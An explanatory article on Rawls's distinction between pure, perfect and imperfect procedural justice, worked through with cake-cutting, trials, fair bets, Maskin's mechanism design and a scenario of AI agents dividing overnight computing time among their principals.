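# Pure, perfect and imperfect procedural justice in lotteries, auctions, negotiations and votes among AI agents

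## What are pure, perfect and imperfect procedural justice?

Procedural justice is the fairness of how people reach a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. One can exist without the other, as when a careful court convicts an innocent person or a corrupt court reaches the right verdict by luck. Most modern discussion of how the two relate starts from section 14 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), in which the American political philosopher John Rawls divided procedural justice into perfect, imperfect and pure types.

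A procedure here is a set of rules that takes what the participants do or report and determines who gets what, or what happens. Rawls's three types of procedural justice differ in whether there is an independent standard for the outcome and, if so, whether the procedure is sure to meet it. An independent standard is a test of whether an outcome is fair or correct that can be stated without mentioning the procedure. Perfect procedural justice has such a standard and a procedure that is sure to meet it. Imperfect procedural justice has the standard, but no feasible procedure is sure to meet it. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard, and whatever results from a fair procedure, properly followed, is fair.

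*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, groups the perfect and imperfect types together as "impure". Rawls did not use that word in section 14, but it highlights that both types judge a procedure by its results. A trial, for example, is a good procedure because of the verdicts it tends to produce, whereas the result of a lottery is acceptable because of the draw that produced it.

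### The cake, the trial and the bets

Rawls illustrated the perfect type with a cake that several people want to share. He assumed that the fair division is an equal one, a standard that is independent of the procedure used to divide the cake. One person cuts the cake, the others choose their pieces, and the cutter takes the last one. A cutter who expects to get the smallest piece does best by cutting equal pieces, because that makes the smallest piece as large as possible. Rawls noted that this assumes a cutter who can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. If either assumption fails, the procedure no longer guarantees an equal division.

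The example also implicitly assumes that everyone values the cake in the same way. Suppose Ann cuts it into three pieces that she likes equally well, and one of them has a marzipan rose. Ben and Carla both value the piece with the rose at half the cake and the other two at a quarter each. Ben chooses first and takes the rose. Carla then gets a piece worth a quarter of the cake to her, while Ben has one that she values at half, so she has grounds for complaint even if all three pieces weigh the same.

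Economists and mathematicians call a division envy-free when no participant prefers another's share to their own. Carla's case fails that test, and it also fails the weaker test of proportionality. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) defines a division among *n* people as proportional when each of them values their own share at no less than 1/*n* of the whole. Carla values hers at a quarter, which is less than a third. For goods whose parts add up in value, as the cake's do here, envy-freeness implies proportionality, because someone who likes their own share at least as well as every other share must think it worth at least 1/*n* of the total.

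The trouble disappears with two people. One cuts the cake into two pieces of equal value to herself, the other takes the piece he prefers, and neither envies the other. The *Lexicon* entry retells Rawls's example in this form, with each person getting at least half by their own estimate, which replaces his standard of equal pieces with a standard of equal value to each person. For larger groups, Ye and Bai (2026) recount in *Cutting Down the Tower* that John Selfridge and John Conway independently found an envy-free procedure for three people in the 1960s. In 1995, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published one for any number of people that always finishes, but nobody could say in advance how many steps it would take. In 2016, Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie set a limit on the number of questions participants must answer about what pieces are worth to them. For *n* people, the limit was a tower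 of six *n*s, each raised to the power of the next, which for four people is a number too long to write down. Ye and Bai reduced the limit to 2 to the power *n*, multiplied by a fixed power of *n*.

Perfect procedures therefore exist for sharing a cake among people with different tastes, at least if the participants answer the questions truthfully, but they are far more complicated than the rule in Rawls's example. Rawls himself thought perfect procedural justice was rare, and perhaps impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

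Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. The standard for a correct verdict is that the court finds the defendant guilty if and only if the defendant committed the offence. The procedure is a hearing with rules of evidence, meant to find out the truth, but the verdict can be false even when everybody follows the law. Rawls attributed such miscarriages of justice to an unlucky combination of circumstances that defeats the purpose of the rules, not to anyone's fault. People who design trials can only look for rules that give the right verdict most of the time while respecting the other aims of the law.

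The fairness of a trial also depends on more than its accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Justice* agrees that the case for trial procedures rests largely on their results, but adds that a procedure can itself treat people well or badly, for instance by letting them present their case or by forcing them to reveal something humiliating. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) retells a story from the psychologists Lind and Tyler about a woman who went to court over a traffic ticket. The judge dismissed the case, the best result she could have had, but she went home angry because he had never listened to her evidence. The outcome met the independent standard, but she had a reasonable complaint about the procedure.

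Rawls illustrates pure procedural justice with gambling. Several people make a series of fair bets, meaning bets with an expected gain of zero. For example, a player who stakes 4 coins on an even-money toss has a half chance of winning 4 and a half chance of losing 4. If three players start with 12 coins each, they may finish with 12 each again, or one of them may finish with all 36. Any division of the 36 coins could result, and no standard makes one division the right one. Whatever the players hold after the last bet is, in Rawls's words, "fair, or at least not unfair". Things can go wrong only in the betting or in what came before it, such as when the coin is loaded or a player was too frightened to refuse.

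### What the pure type requires

For Rawls, following a set of rules makes a result fair only under certain conditions. The players must enter the bets freely, nobody may cheat, and the circumstances in which they start must be fair. These are background conditions, which must hold before a procedure starts for its result to count as fair. A game does not meet them if a player joins because he owes money to the man running it, even if the coin is fair.

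Pure procedural justice, unlike the other two types, also requires that someone actually carry out the procedure. Suppose a thief empties the pockets of two other players and then points out that he could have won all 36 coins in a series of fair bets. The distribution is still unjust because the bets never took place. Rawls argued that if a possible history of fair bets were enough, almost any distribution of goods would count as just. A cake, by contrast, can be divided fairly without cutting and choosing, by measuring out equal slices, because there is an independent standard for the right outcome. Pure procedural justice has no such standard, so the just outcome can't be identified without carrying out the procedure.

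Background conditions can also become less fair over time. Oba's *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality* traces how Rawls later stressed that many separately fair transactions can add up to an unfair starting point for the next round, so the rules must include regular corrections. Rawls's example was the draft in professional sport, where the teams that finished lowest last season get the first pick of the new players. Without the draft, the winners would grow stronger every year even if nobody cheated.

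### What Rawls used the idea for

Rawls used gambling to illustrate pure procedural justice, but he wanted the idea mainly for the distribution of income and wealth. He argued that if a society's constitution, economy and schools are just, then whatever shares people end up with by following the public rules are also just, at least within a certain range. Nobody has to track each person's changing position or approve each transaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes this as putting the effort into fair "rules of the game" and then leaving people free to play. People disagree about whether following a procedure can be enough to make a distribution fair.

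Rawls contrasted this with allocative justice, in which someone divides a given stock of goods among particular people whose needs and desires are known. These people did not produce the goods together and have no prior claims on them. He thought it natural in such cases to divide the goods according to need or desire, or to aim for the greatest total satisfaction. Utilitarians extend that last aim to society as a whole, which gives them an independent standard for judging every distribution. Rawls therefore classed the utilitarian view of social institutions as a case of imperfect procedural justice.

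Rawls also bases his theory as a whole on pure procedural justice. In his thought experiment of the original position, imagined parties choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about human society but not their own class, talents or aims in life, so none of them can tailor the principles to their own advantage. The original position is meant to be a fair procedure, so that whatever principles the parties choose are just.

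Rawls, on the other hand, classed constitutions as cases of imperfect procedural justice. The standard for legislation comes from his two principles of justice. One secures equal basic liberties for everyone. The other allows only those economic inequalities that most benefit the least advantaged and that attach to positions open to all. No set of political rules guarantees that every law a legislature passes will satisfy these principles. Rawls therefore judged a constitution by whether its political process respects equal liberty and whether that process is more likely than the feasible alternatives to produce just laws. On many questions of economic policy, though, the principles rule out some laws but do not determine which of the others to choose. Rawls described these cases as quasi-pure procedural justice, in which a fair procedure is used to choose among the outcomes that an independent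 standard permits.

### Twelve hours of computing time

The same distinction applies when the requests come from agents, meaning AI systems that act for a person or organisation, called the principal. Suppose a shared computer is free for 12 hours overnight and three agents request time on it, one for a university laboratory, one for a newspaper and one for a small manufacturer. The value of a share depends on what it does for the principal.

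Besides envy-freeness, another common test of outcomes is Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Even giving the newspaper all 12 hours passes this test if the newspaper can use them all, because moving any hour to another agent would make the newspaper worse off. The other two principals would still envy it.

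If the standard is equal hours, a scheduling program that assigns 4 hours to each agent meets it every time the program works. Rawls's cake rule would also meet it. One agent marks off three blocks and takes the last, so if it marked off 5, 4 and 3 hours, it would end up with 3. Both are examples of perfect procedural justice. If all the hours are equally useful, the result is also envy-free, but it may not be Pareto efficient. If the laboratory's job takes only 2 hours, its other 2 are wasted, and giving them to the newspaper would help one principal without hurting anyone else. If some hours are more useful than others, the result may not be envy-free either. For example, a block that starts at 1 a.m. is worthless to the newspaper if it goes to press at midnight.

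Now suppose the standard is need, so that hours should be proportional to the computing each job requires. The laboratory's job requires 9 hours, the newspaper's 6 and the manufacturer's 3. The total is 18 hours but only 12 are available, so each should get two thirds of its requirement, or 6, 4 and 2 hours. Nobody knows the true requirements in advance. A judge, who may be a person or another program, reads the agents' descriptions of their jobs, estimates the requirements at 7½, 6 and 4½ hours, and awards 5, 4 and 3. The laboratory gets an hour too few and the manufacturer an hour too many, even though the judge may have done everything properly. Better evidence would make such errors smaller, but running times are hard to predict and each principal gains if its agent overstates the job. No feasible procedure is therefore sure to produce the correct division, which makes this a case of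 imperfect procedural justice. Envy is a poor guide to whether a division meets this standard, because even under the correct one the manufacturer has 2 hours for a 3-hour job and would prefer the laboratory's 6.

Suppose instead that the machine can take only one job a night, and the three principals have equally good claims to it. Then there is no independent standard for who should win. The operator holds a draw in which each agent has a one in three chance, and the newspaper's agent wins the whole night. Before the draw, each principal could expect 4 hours on average. Afterwards the newspaper has 12 hours and the others have none, and this result is fair if the draw was fair.

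| Rule | Laboratory | Newspaper | Manufacturer | What the standard requires | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4, 4, 4 | Perfect |
| Judge of need | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6, 4, 2 | Imperfect |
| Fair draw | 0 | 12 | 0 | No particular division | Pure |

Rawls's conditions apply directly here. An agent that enters under two names holds two of the four tickets, so it has a 1/2 chance of winning and each of the others has 1/4. An operator who favours the manufacturer and repeats the draw once if it loses raises the manufacturer's chance from 1/3 to 5/9. An operator who skips the draw and gives the night to the newspaper, arguing that it might have won anyway, is in the same position as the thief with the 36 coins.

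This version depends heavily on the supposition that the claims are equal. Twelve hours that three known claimants want, and that none of them produced, look very much like a case of allocative justice, and if one of the jobs were plainly more urgent, Rawls would presumably have allocated them by need. Real cases are often harder to classify than the definitions suggest.

### Why the type matters

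Whether a bad-looking outcome is evidence of unfairness depends on the type of procedural justice. An auditor might see only one night's log, which shows 5 hours for the laboratory, 4 for the newspaper and 3 for the manufacturer. If the rule was an equal split, the log proves that something went wrong. If a judge awarded the hours according to need, the auditor could identify a mistake only after learning the true requirements. Even then, one mistake would not show bias, because fair judges make mistakes too. The auditor would need to see errors favouring the same principal over many nights to suspect bias.

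*Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on choosing metrics for the impact of AI systems, considers a reading of Rawls on which one must look at outcomes to tell whether a process is just, so separate measures of the process might be superfluous. This reading fits the trial and the judge of need reasonably well, apart from the complaint of people like the woman with the traffic ticket. It does not fit the bets or the draw, where the auditor learns nothing from who got what until she knows how they got it.

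Caiata and colleagues propose a measure of procedural fairness inspired by Rawls's pure type. They call a way of choosing among options procedurally fair when each of *N* agents controls 1/*N* of the probability and all of that share goes to options the agent ranks first. In the draw for the computer, each agent's favourite option is that its own principal gets the night, so a fair draw gives each principal a one-third chance. A draw with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would score 5/6 on their scale, where 1 is fully fair. The score depends on the chances, not on who wins.

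So the laboratory has no grounds for complaint merely because it got no hours. It would have to show that the draw was biased, that someone entered twice, or that the operator kept drawing until the name they wanted came up. Repeated results can help show this. If the newspaper's agent won ten nights in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 59,049 under a fair draw, anyone would be right to inspect the draw.

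## How can the three types be told apart in a given case?

Rawls's definitions suggest classifying a case by whether there is an independent standard and, if so, whether any feasible procedure is sure to meet it. The philosopher Martin Gustafsson raised a difficulty about the word "sure" in *On Rawls's Distinction between Perfect and Imperfect Procedural Justice* (*Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, 2004). He argued that whether a case is perfect or imperfect depends on how one specifies the procedure.

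### What counts as following the procedure

If "following the procedure" for sharing a cake includes cutting accurately and choosing sensibly, everyone who follows it gets an equal piece, but only because the description of the procedure already includes that result. If it means only cutting the cake somewhere and taking the last piece, equal pieces are no longer guaranteed, because the cutter may have a shaky hand or be happy with the smallest piece.

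A trial can also be described in both ways. If following the procedure requires witnesses to remember correctly and jurors to draw only true conclusions, a trial convicts all the guilty and nobody else. If it requires only that the hearing follow the rules of evidence, mistakes remain possible. Rawls's two examples might then differ only because he included favourable assumptions in his description of the cake division but not of the trial. His text gives this worry some support, because he listed the assumptions about the cutter and then wrote that "we can ignore these details".

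Research on cake-cutting uses both descriptions. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (2018) assumes that people reveal their true valuations, and defines a procedure as a function that takes a cake-cutting problem and returns an allocation. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) treats honesty as a choice and proves that cut-and-choose is "obviously manipulable". Under the rule, the cutter is supposed to mark the point that divides the cake into two pieces they value equally. A truthful cutter gets exactly half, whatever the other person does. A cutter who marks a different point may get more, so even someone who compares only the best cases can see that a false answer might get them more.

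### Rules and assumptions

The best reply to Gustafsson is to fix in advance what counts as a rule and what counts as an assumption about behaviour. In section 10 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had already separated an institution's constitutive rules, which establish its rights and duties, from the "strategies and maxims" people use to benefit most from it. He treated the strategies as part of the theory of the institution, not part of the institution itself. He added that designers still have to study them, because ideally the rules lead people who pursue their own interests to do what justice requires.

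Rawls's rules for dividing the cake don't require equal pieces. They give the cutter a reason to cut equally, so they guarantee equal pieces only if the cutter can cut accurately and prefers a larger piece to a smaller one.

The trial can reach the wrong verdict even under equally favourable assumptions, where everyone obeys the law, the witnesses are honest, and the jurors are intelligent and careful. An honest witness can mistake one stranger for another, and the only person who could confirm an alibi may have died. The cake is divided correctly under comparable assumptions, so the difference between the two cases does not depend on how they are described.

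The assumptions for the trial can't include infallible jurors, because that only restates the standard. An acceptable assumption describes what the participants want, know and can do, in terms that somebody could check without knowing the right outcome of the case. For example, somebody could test a cutter's steadiness beforehand by having them cut another cake and weighing the pieces. The line between perfect and imperfect procedures isn't completely sharp, since a cutter who is accurate to within 5 grams guarantees pieces that are equal only to about that margin.

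In *The Globalization of What?*, an article on international criminal law, Poama (2012) defends the view that criminal justice is a case of imperfect procedural justice and names Gustafsson among the view's opponents. Poama argues that legal procedures let people recognise a decision as a criminal verdict, which would be difficult if the court had read it from a sacrificed sheep's liver. They do not guarantee that the verdict is right. This supports the reply to Gustafsson, because an observer can establish whether a court followed its rules without first establishing whether the defendant is guilty.

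Gustafsson's argument still shows that a set of rules is perfect only relative to a standard and to assumptions about behaviour. Some guarantees need much weaker assumptions than others. Psomas (2026), in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, gives an envy-free procedure for any number of people that can be described and proved correct in a few pages. Like Ye and Bai's procedure, it works by asking participants what pieces are worth to them. Because it has to work for any tastes the answers could reflect, a truthful participant ends up without envy even if the others lie, as long as their lies are consistent with one another.

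Rawls's definition of the imperfect type also depends on which procedures are feasible, not just on the one in use. If the person cutting a cake takes the first piece instead of the last, the pieces will probably be unequal. Sharing a cake is still a case of perfect procedural justice, despite the bad procedure, because a better one is available.

### The types in the language of mechanism design

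Economists explicitly separate rules, behaviour and standards in mechanism design, the study of rules that produce desired results when participants are self-interested. Maskin's Nobel Prize lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), illustrates the approach with an energy authority that must choose one source of energy for two consumers, Alice and Bob. How they rank the sources depends on which of two states the world is in, and they know the state but the authority does not.

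| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gas | Nuclear | Nuclear | Oil |
| 2 | Oil | Oil | Gas | Gas |
| 3 | Coal | Coal | Coal | Coal |
| 4 | Nuclear | Gas | Oil | Nuclear |

The authority wants an energy source that is the first or second choice of both consumers, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. This criterion is a social choice rule, usually written F, which lists the acceptable outcomes for each state of the world. It serves as Rawls's independent standard.

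The authority could ask both consumers what the state is, follow their answer if they agree and toss a coin between oil and gas if they don't. But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always reports state 1. Because their reports always conflict, the authority tosses the coin every time and makes the wrong choice half the time.

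Maskin's solution is a mechanism, a small game in which Alice chooses "top" or "bottom" and Bob chooses "left" or "right". Top and left give oil, top and right give coal, bottom and left give nuclear power, and bottom and right give gas. In state 1, left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice then prefers top, which gives oil. In state 2, bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob then prefers right, which gives gas. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only their own. In each state, the pair of choices described here is the only Nash equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random.

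So the energy problem belongs to the perfect type if one can rely on Alice and Bob to play the equilibrium. For some other standards, Maskin shows that no mechanism will work. Suppose that Bob's ranking is nuclear power, oil, coal, gas in both states. Alice's is gas, oil, coal, nuclear power in state 1, and in state 2 she only swaps the last two. Suppose also that F requires oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Any mechanism that implements F must have an equilibrium that gives oil in state 1. Bob has no reason to deviate from it in state 2, because his ranking is the same. Alice could gain only by getting gas, but she also preferred gas to oil in state 1, so she would have deviated then if that could get her gas. The choices that gave oil are therefore still an equilibrium in state 2, where F requires nuclear power.

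The general condition is called monotonicity. If an outcome is acceptable in one state, it must remain acceptable in any other state where it has not fallen in anyone's ranking relative to any alternative. Maskin proved that a rule without this property cannot be implemented in Nash equilibrium. Such theorems give a precise meaning to Rawls's phrase "no feasible procedure", and the impossibility results for bargaining do something similar.

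The three types can be stated formally using definitions from Maskin and Sjostrom's *Implementation Theory* (2002). Let E be the set of equilibrium outcomes in a given state, and F the set of outcomes the standard permits in that state. Full implementation means that E equals F in every state. Weak implementation means that, in every state, E is not empty and every outcome in E is also in F. Full implementation is sufficient for the perfect type but not necessary. If a standard permits ten divisions of a cake, a perfect procedure has to produce one of them, but it need not be able to produce the other nine. Weak implementation is therefore the closer match, though the two are the same when F contains exactly one outcome in every state. In the imperfect type, every feasible mechanism has a positive probability of producing an outcome outside F. In the pure type, there is no standard to define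 F.

### Where the translation is loose

An equilibrium is a prediction of what people will do, and it may be wrong. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that a designer cannot simply choose the equilibrium concept that makes the mechanism work. In experiments, behaviour depends even on irrelevant features of a game, such as the labels of the strategies. A strategy-proof mechanism depends less on the prediction, because telling the truth is best for each participant whatever the others do. Some auctions are strategy-proof, but many standards have no satisfactory mechanism of this kind.

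It is also not enough for the right outcome to be one possible equilibrium. Suppose three people all know the state, and an official asks each of them to report it and ignores a single dissenter. When all three give the same report, nobody can change the result by deviating alone. It is therefore an equilibrium for all three to tell the truth, but also for all three to report the same falsehood. A procedure like this can produce the right result for years and then produce a wrong one without anybody breaking a rule.

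The theory explains part of why trials are imperfect, but it leaves out evidence. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, a rule can be implemented only if it is ordinal, meaning that it never requires different outcomes in two states where everyone's rankings are the same. If a defendant wants an acquittal and a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, their rankings are the same in both states. The equilibria are then the same too, so no mechanism based on their choices alone can separate the guilty from the innocent. Real trials do better because a fingerprint or a receipt may exist in one state and not in the other, whereas the basic model assumes that every participant can send the same messages in every state.

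A positive probability of failure also doesn't show how serious the problem is. Maskin and Sjostrom describe "virtual" implementation, in which the designer accepts a small chance of a bad outcome. With at least three participants and some technical conditions, a designer can implement any ordinal rule this way and make that chance as small as they like. A mechanism that fails once in a million runs and a court that convicts one innocent person in twenty are both imperfect, but nobody knows how to set a court's error rate at will.

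The translation works worst for pure procedural justice. If F permits every outcome, to represent the absence of a standard, then every mechanism implements F, even stealing the other players' coins. Rawls wanted to exclude such theft when he insisted that the bets must actually take place. Maskin and Sjostrom call their approach consequentialist because the structure of a mechanism does not matter if its equilibrium outcomes are good, whereas in the pure type only the structure and the background conditions matter. They mention separate research that comes closer to the pure type by using mechanisms to represent rights. In that research, a person "has a say" if their actions can influence the outcome in at least some circumstances, which depends on the rules rather than the results.

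### Divide-and-choose with numbers

Even a simple procedure can change type when the standard or the assumptions change. In divide-and-choose, which is cut-and-choose for any collection of goods, one participant makes two piles and the other picks one. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2022) note in *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences* that business partners use it in buy-sell agreements and siblings use it to divide inheritances.

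Suppose two agents, A and B, divide a machine's computing time and memory for their principals. A's principal values all the computing time at 60 and all the memory at 40. B's principal values them at 30 and 70. Both resources can be divided, and half of a resource is worth half as much.

If A makes the piles and knows B's values, A should keep the resource with the higher ratio of its own value to B's. The ratio is 60/30 = 2 for time and 40/70, or about 0.57, for memory. A therefore keeps the time and offers B just enough memory to make B choose that pile. B is indifferent between the piles when offered 5/7 of the memory, which is worth 50 to it. A offers slightly more than that and keeps the rest, which is worth nearly 60 + 2/7 × 40, or about 71.4, to A. B gets just over 50.

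If A knows nothing about B's values, it can protect itself by making two piles that are each worth 50 to A. For example, A could split both resources in half, which gives each side 50. It could also put 5/6 of the time in one pile and everything else in the other. B then takes the second pile, which is worth 70 + 1/6 × 30 = 75 to it. In the last row of the table, A gets all the time and 1/11 of the memory. This division gives both sides the same value and wastes nothing, but cutting and choosing does not produce it here.

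| Division | Worth to A | Worth to B | Envy-free | Pareto efficient | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cuts, knowing B's values | 71.4 | Just over 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A halves both resources | 50 | 50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sets 5/6 of the time against the rest | 50 | 75 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal gains without waste | 63.6 | 63.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three cuts lead to envy-free divisions, so the procedure looks perfect by that standard. If the standard is equal gains, which economists call equitability, the procedure fails whenever one side has an advantage to use, and which side has it depends on what A knows.

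Tossing a coin for the role of divider only makes the chances more even. If both sides know each other's values and B divides, B keeps 75 and A gets 50. Before the toss, A can therefore expect about 60.7 and B 62.5, both less than the 63.6 each would get from the equal division.

By Maskin's theorem, no mechanism can implement equal gains without waste in Nash equilibrium, because that standard is not monotonic. Suppose A's values change from 60 and 40 to 90 and 10 while B's stay the same. A's share in the last row, all the time and a little memory, does not fall in A's ranking relative to any other share. Monotonicity would therefore require that division to remain acceptable, but it is now worth 90.9 to A and 63.6 to B, while the equal division would give each 75. So with the same agents and the same machine, the case is perfect by the standard of envy-freeness and imperfect by that of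 equal gains.

That result also depends on how participants are assumed to behave. Maskin and Sjostrom describe a mechanism for participants who play a Nash equilibrium and never use a dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Each participant reports both sides' preferences and receives nothing if its report about the other contradicts the other's own report. This mechanism implements a much wider range of standards, apparently including equal gains. However, it sometimes leaves the machine idle, so people may not want to use it in practice.

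Envy-freeness can also fail when A is unsure of B's values. Suppose A thinks it 95% likely that B's values are 30 and 70, and 5% likely that they are 40 and 60. A could offer 5/6 of the memory, which B would accept in either case, and keep a pile worth 66.7. Or it could offer just over 5/7 and keep 71.4 if B's values are 30 and 70. If they are 40 and 60, B takes the pile that A wanted, and A is left with 28.6 and envies B. The smaller offer is still better on average, at about 69.3, so A will take the risk if it wants the highest expected value. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser analyse this trade-off in general and find that, under fairly mild assumptions, the chooser does better when there are few goods and the divider does better when there are many.

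Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can also learn each other's values. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who share an identical cake in every round. If the chooser nearly always takes the piece it likes better, the cutter can find the chooser's point of indifference by a kind of binary search. In the example, A might offer 3/4 of the memory on the first night, which B accepts, then 5/8 and 11/16, which B refuses, and then 23/32, which B accepts. After four nights A keeps 71.25 of a possible 71.4, although it did badly on the two nights when B refused. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (2026) finds, however, that when the cutter may divide the cake into arbitrarily complicated pieces, the chooser's yes-or-no decisions may reveal too little to work out its preferences. Brânzei and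 colleagues also show that fair long-run shares are achievable, but a chooser that always picks its favourite piece doesn't secure them.

Sometimes no procedure can meet the standard. An article in Nautilus explains that for two people, there is always a division that is envy-free, efficient and equitable. In *N-Person Cake-Cutting*, Brams, Jones and Klamler (2011) constructed a cake for three people that has no such division, however many cuts one makes, so better information or more honest participants would not help.

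### A test for classifying a case

1. State the standard without mentioning the procedure. If this proves difficult, imagine an observer who knows every fact about the participants and their claims, and ask whether the observer could name the right outcome before the procedure begins. In a trial the observer could. In a draw between equally good claims the observer could not, and the case is pure, provided that the draw and its background conditions are fair.
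2. Check how many outcomes meet the standard. If there are several, and nothing but a fair procedure can decide between them, the case is quasi-pure. If there are circumstances in which no outcome meets it, the standard needs changing before anyone looks for a procedure.
3. List the rules, including only those that an observer could check without knowing the right outcome. List separately what the participants are assumed to want, know and be able to do.
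4. Ask whether every result that can occur under those rules and assumptions meets the standard. If it does, the case is perfect relative to that standard and those assumptions.
5. If it does not, look for other feasible rules that would meet the standard under the same assumptions. If they exist, the present procedure is a bad one and somebody should replace it. If they don't, the case is imperfect, and the remaining choice is between procedures that make different errors at different rates.

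## Can following a procedure be enough to make an outcome fair?

Rawls's definition of the pure type doesn't show that anything falls under it. William Nelson questioned whether anything does in *The Very Idea of Pure Procedural Justice* (1980), and the political theorist Glen Newey (2012) found none of Rawls's three types satisfactory. The argument for pure procedural justice has four premises:

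1. No independent standard picks out the right outcome.
2. The rules are fair.
3. The background conditions are fair.
4. The participants followed the rules.

To conclude that the outcome is fair, whatever it is, one must also assume that fair rules applied under fair conditions make the result fair.

### What supports the premises

The first premise is strongest when claims are equal, as in the draw for a machine that can run only one job, because there is no right answer to find. People also defend it by saying that nobody can discover the right answer, but this argument is weaker. It is unjust for an innocent person to be in prison for a burglary even if the court had no way to find out who committed it.

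In politics, the usual reason for treating a procedure as enough is that people disagree. *A Pluralist Critique of Contractarian Proceduralism* (1998) notes that purely procedural justice looks especially attractive in societies with conflicting conceptions of the good. Brandstedt (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Pure Procedural Climate Justice*, applies the idea to climate change, where governments have argued for decades about who should bear the costs. Newey objects that imperfect procedural justice assumes an authoritative source of justice other than procedures, an objection that has more force in a dispute over taxes than in a burglary case. However, people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Their disagreement gives them a reason to settle the matter by a procedure all sides accept and to live with the result, but showing that the result is fair takes a further argument.

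The second premise is about the rules. Rawls counted a bet as fair when its expected gain is zero. Butt (2012), in *Option luck, gambling, and fairness*, points out that this differs from an equal chance of winning. If A bets £1 at odds of 2 to 1 that a die will land on 1 or 2, A has a one in three chance of winning £2 and a two in three chance of losing £1, so A's expected gain is zero. If A and B toss a coin, and A pays £100 on heads while B pays £200 on tails, their chances are equal but A gains £50 a toss on average. Zero expected gain seems the better test for bets, because a bigger prize can make up for a smaller chance. In a free draw for a single prize, nothing makes up for a smaller chance, so people with equal claims should have equal chances.

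The third premise, which covers free entry, honesty and fair starting shares, is hard to reconcile with the first. If the starting shares have to be fair, then a standard applies to the distribution of coins before the bet, and it isn't obvious why it should stop applying afterwards. A defender might answer that a football match has to start at 0–0, yet nobody thinks it ought to end in a draw. However, the footballers' play accounts for the score, while two people tossing a coin do nothing comparable to account for the result.

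The fourth premise can fail without anybody cheating. Suppose the players discover after the bet that the coin was bent and lands heads six times in ten. They never made the fair bet they had agreed to. A court that discovers a false verdict can replace it with the right one, but the players have no right result to restore. They can only return the stakes and toss a fair coin.

### Consent, odds and starting shares

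The philosopher G. A. Cohen tested the argument on a bet that seems to satisfy every premise, and Butt's article is a reply to him. A and B are alike in every respect that matters to justice, and each has $100,000. Both enjoy gambling, so they each bet half their money on the toss of a fair coin. Changing one condition at a time shows what each contributes.

| Case | Consent | Zero expected gain | Fair starting shares | Holdings afterwards |
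|---|---|---|---|---|
| G. A. Cohen's bet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Winner $150,000, loser $50,000 |
| An official tosses the coin and moves the money without asking | No | Yes | Yes | Winner $150,000, loser $50,000 |
| B pays $50,000 on losing, A pays only $25,000 | Yes | No | Yes | A $150,000 and B $50,000, or A $75,000 and B $125,000 |
| A starts with $190,000 and B with $10,000, and each stakes $5,000 | Yes | Yes | No | A $195,000 and B $5,000, or A $185,000 and B $15,000 |

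In the second case, the loser can object that the official took $50,000 that belonged to him, and equal odds don't answer that objection. When people stake what they already own, fairness therefore depends mostly on their consent. But in a draw for an idle machine, none of the principals owns the night's computing, and the operator can give it to only one of them, so equal odds make the draw fair even to a loser who never agreed to it.

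Consent can also make up for poor odds, at least in part. Butt gives the example of casinos, which profit from statistically unfair bets. On a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, one of them a zero, a £10 bet on red loses 27 pence on average. Butt doesn't think this makes the outcomes unfair or illegitimate, and a gambler who knows about the zero is in a weak position to complain. But neither consent nor good odds can make the outcome fair in the fourth case, where A has stolen $90,000 of the starting money. A fair bet would only move some of the stolen money around.

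G. A. Cohen argued that even in the first case the outcome isn't fair, and that the loser can't complain only because he agreed to the bet. Cohen compared this with a group whose members all decide to give half of what they have to two particular members. If ten people start with $100 each, the two end up with $300 each and the other eight with $50 each. Cohen called such a result legitimate, meaning roughly that nobody has a just grievance against it, and he thought it would be wrong to undo it against the members' wishes. He still considered it unfair, because it fails the test that made the original shares fair.

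Cohen was arguing against a view he attributed to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used the term "option luck" for how deliberate gambles turn out. Dworkin held that equality doesn't require the state to reverse the resulting inequalities. Rawls described the gamblers' holdings more cautiously, as "fair, or at least not unfair", but Cohen's argument also applies to the weaker claim that they are not unfair.

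Butt accepts Cohen's verdict on this bet for the sake of argument but denies that it extends to every gamble. He proposes that an inequality is fair only if it results from some morally relevant difference between people. Calling heads instead of tails isn't such a difference, so the winner of Cohen's bet has no fair claim to be richer. But if one person invests in an expedition to recover cargo from a sunken ship and another declines, they have chosen different risks. Butt argues that one can coherently treat this difference as making the resulting inequality fair, even though its size depends on luck. He finds the case easiest to make when a gamble might add to the total resources available, as a salvage expedition might. It is harder to make for someone who buys twenty times as many lottery tickets as a neighbour and wins.

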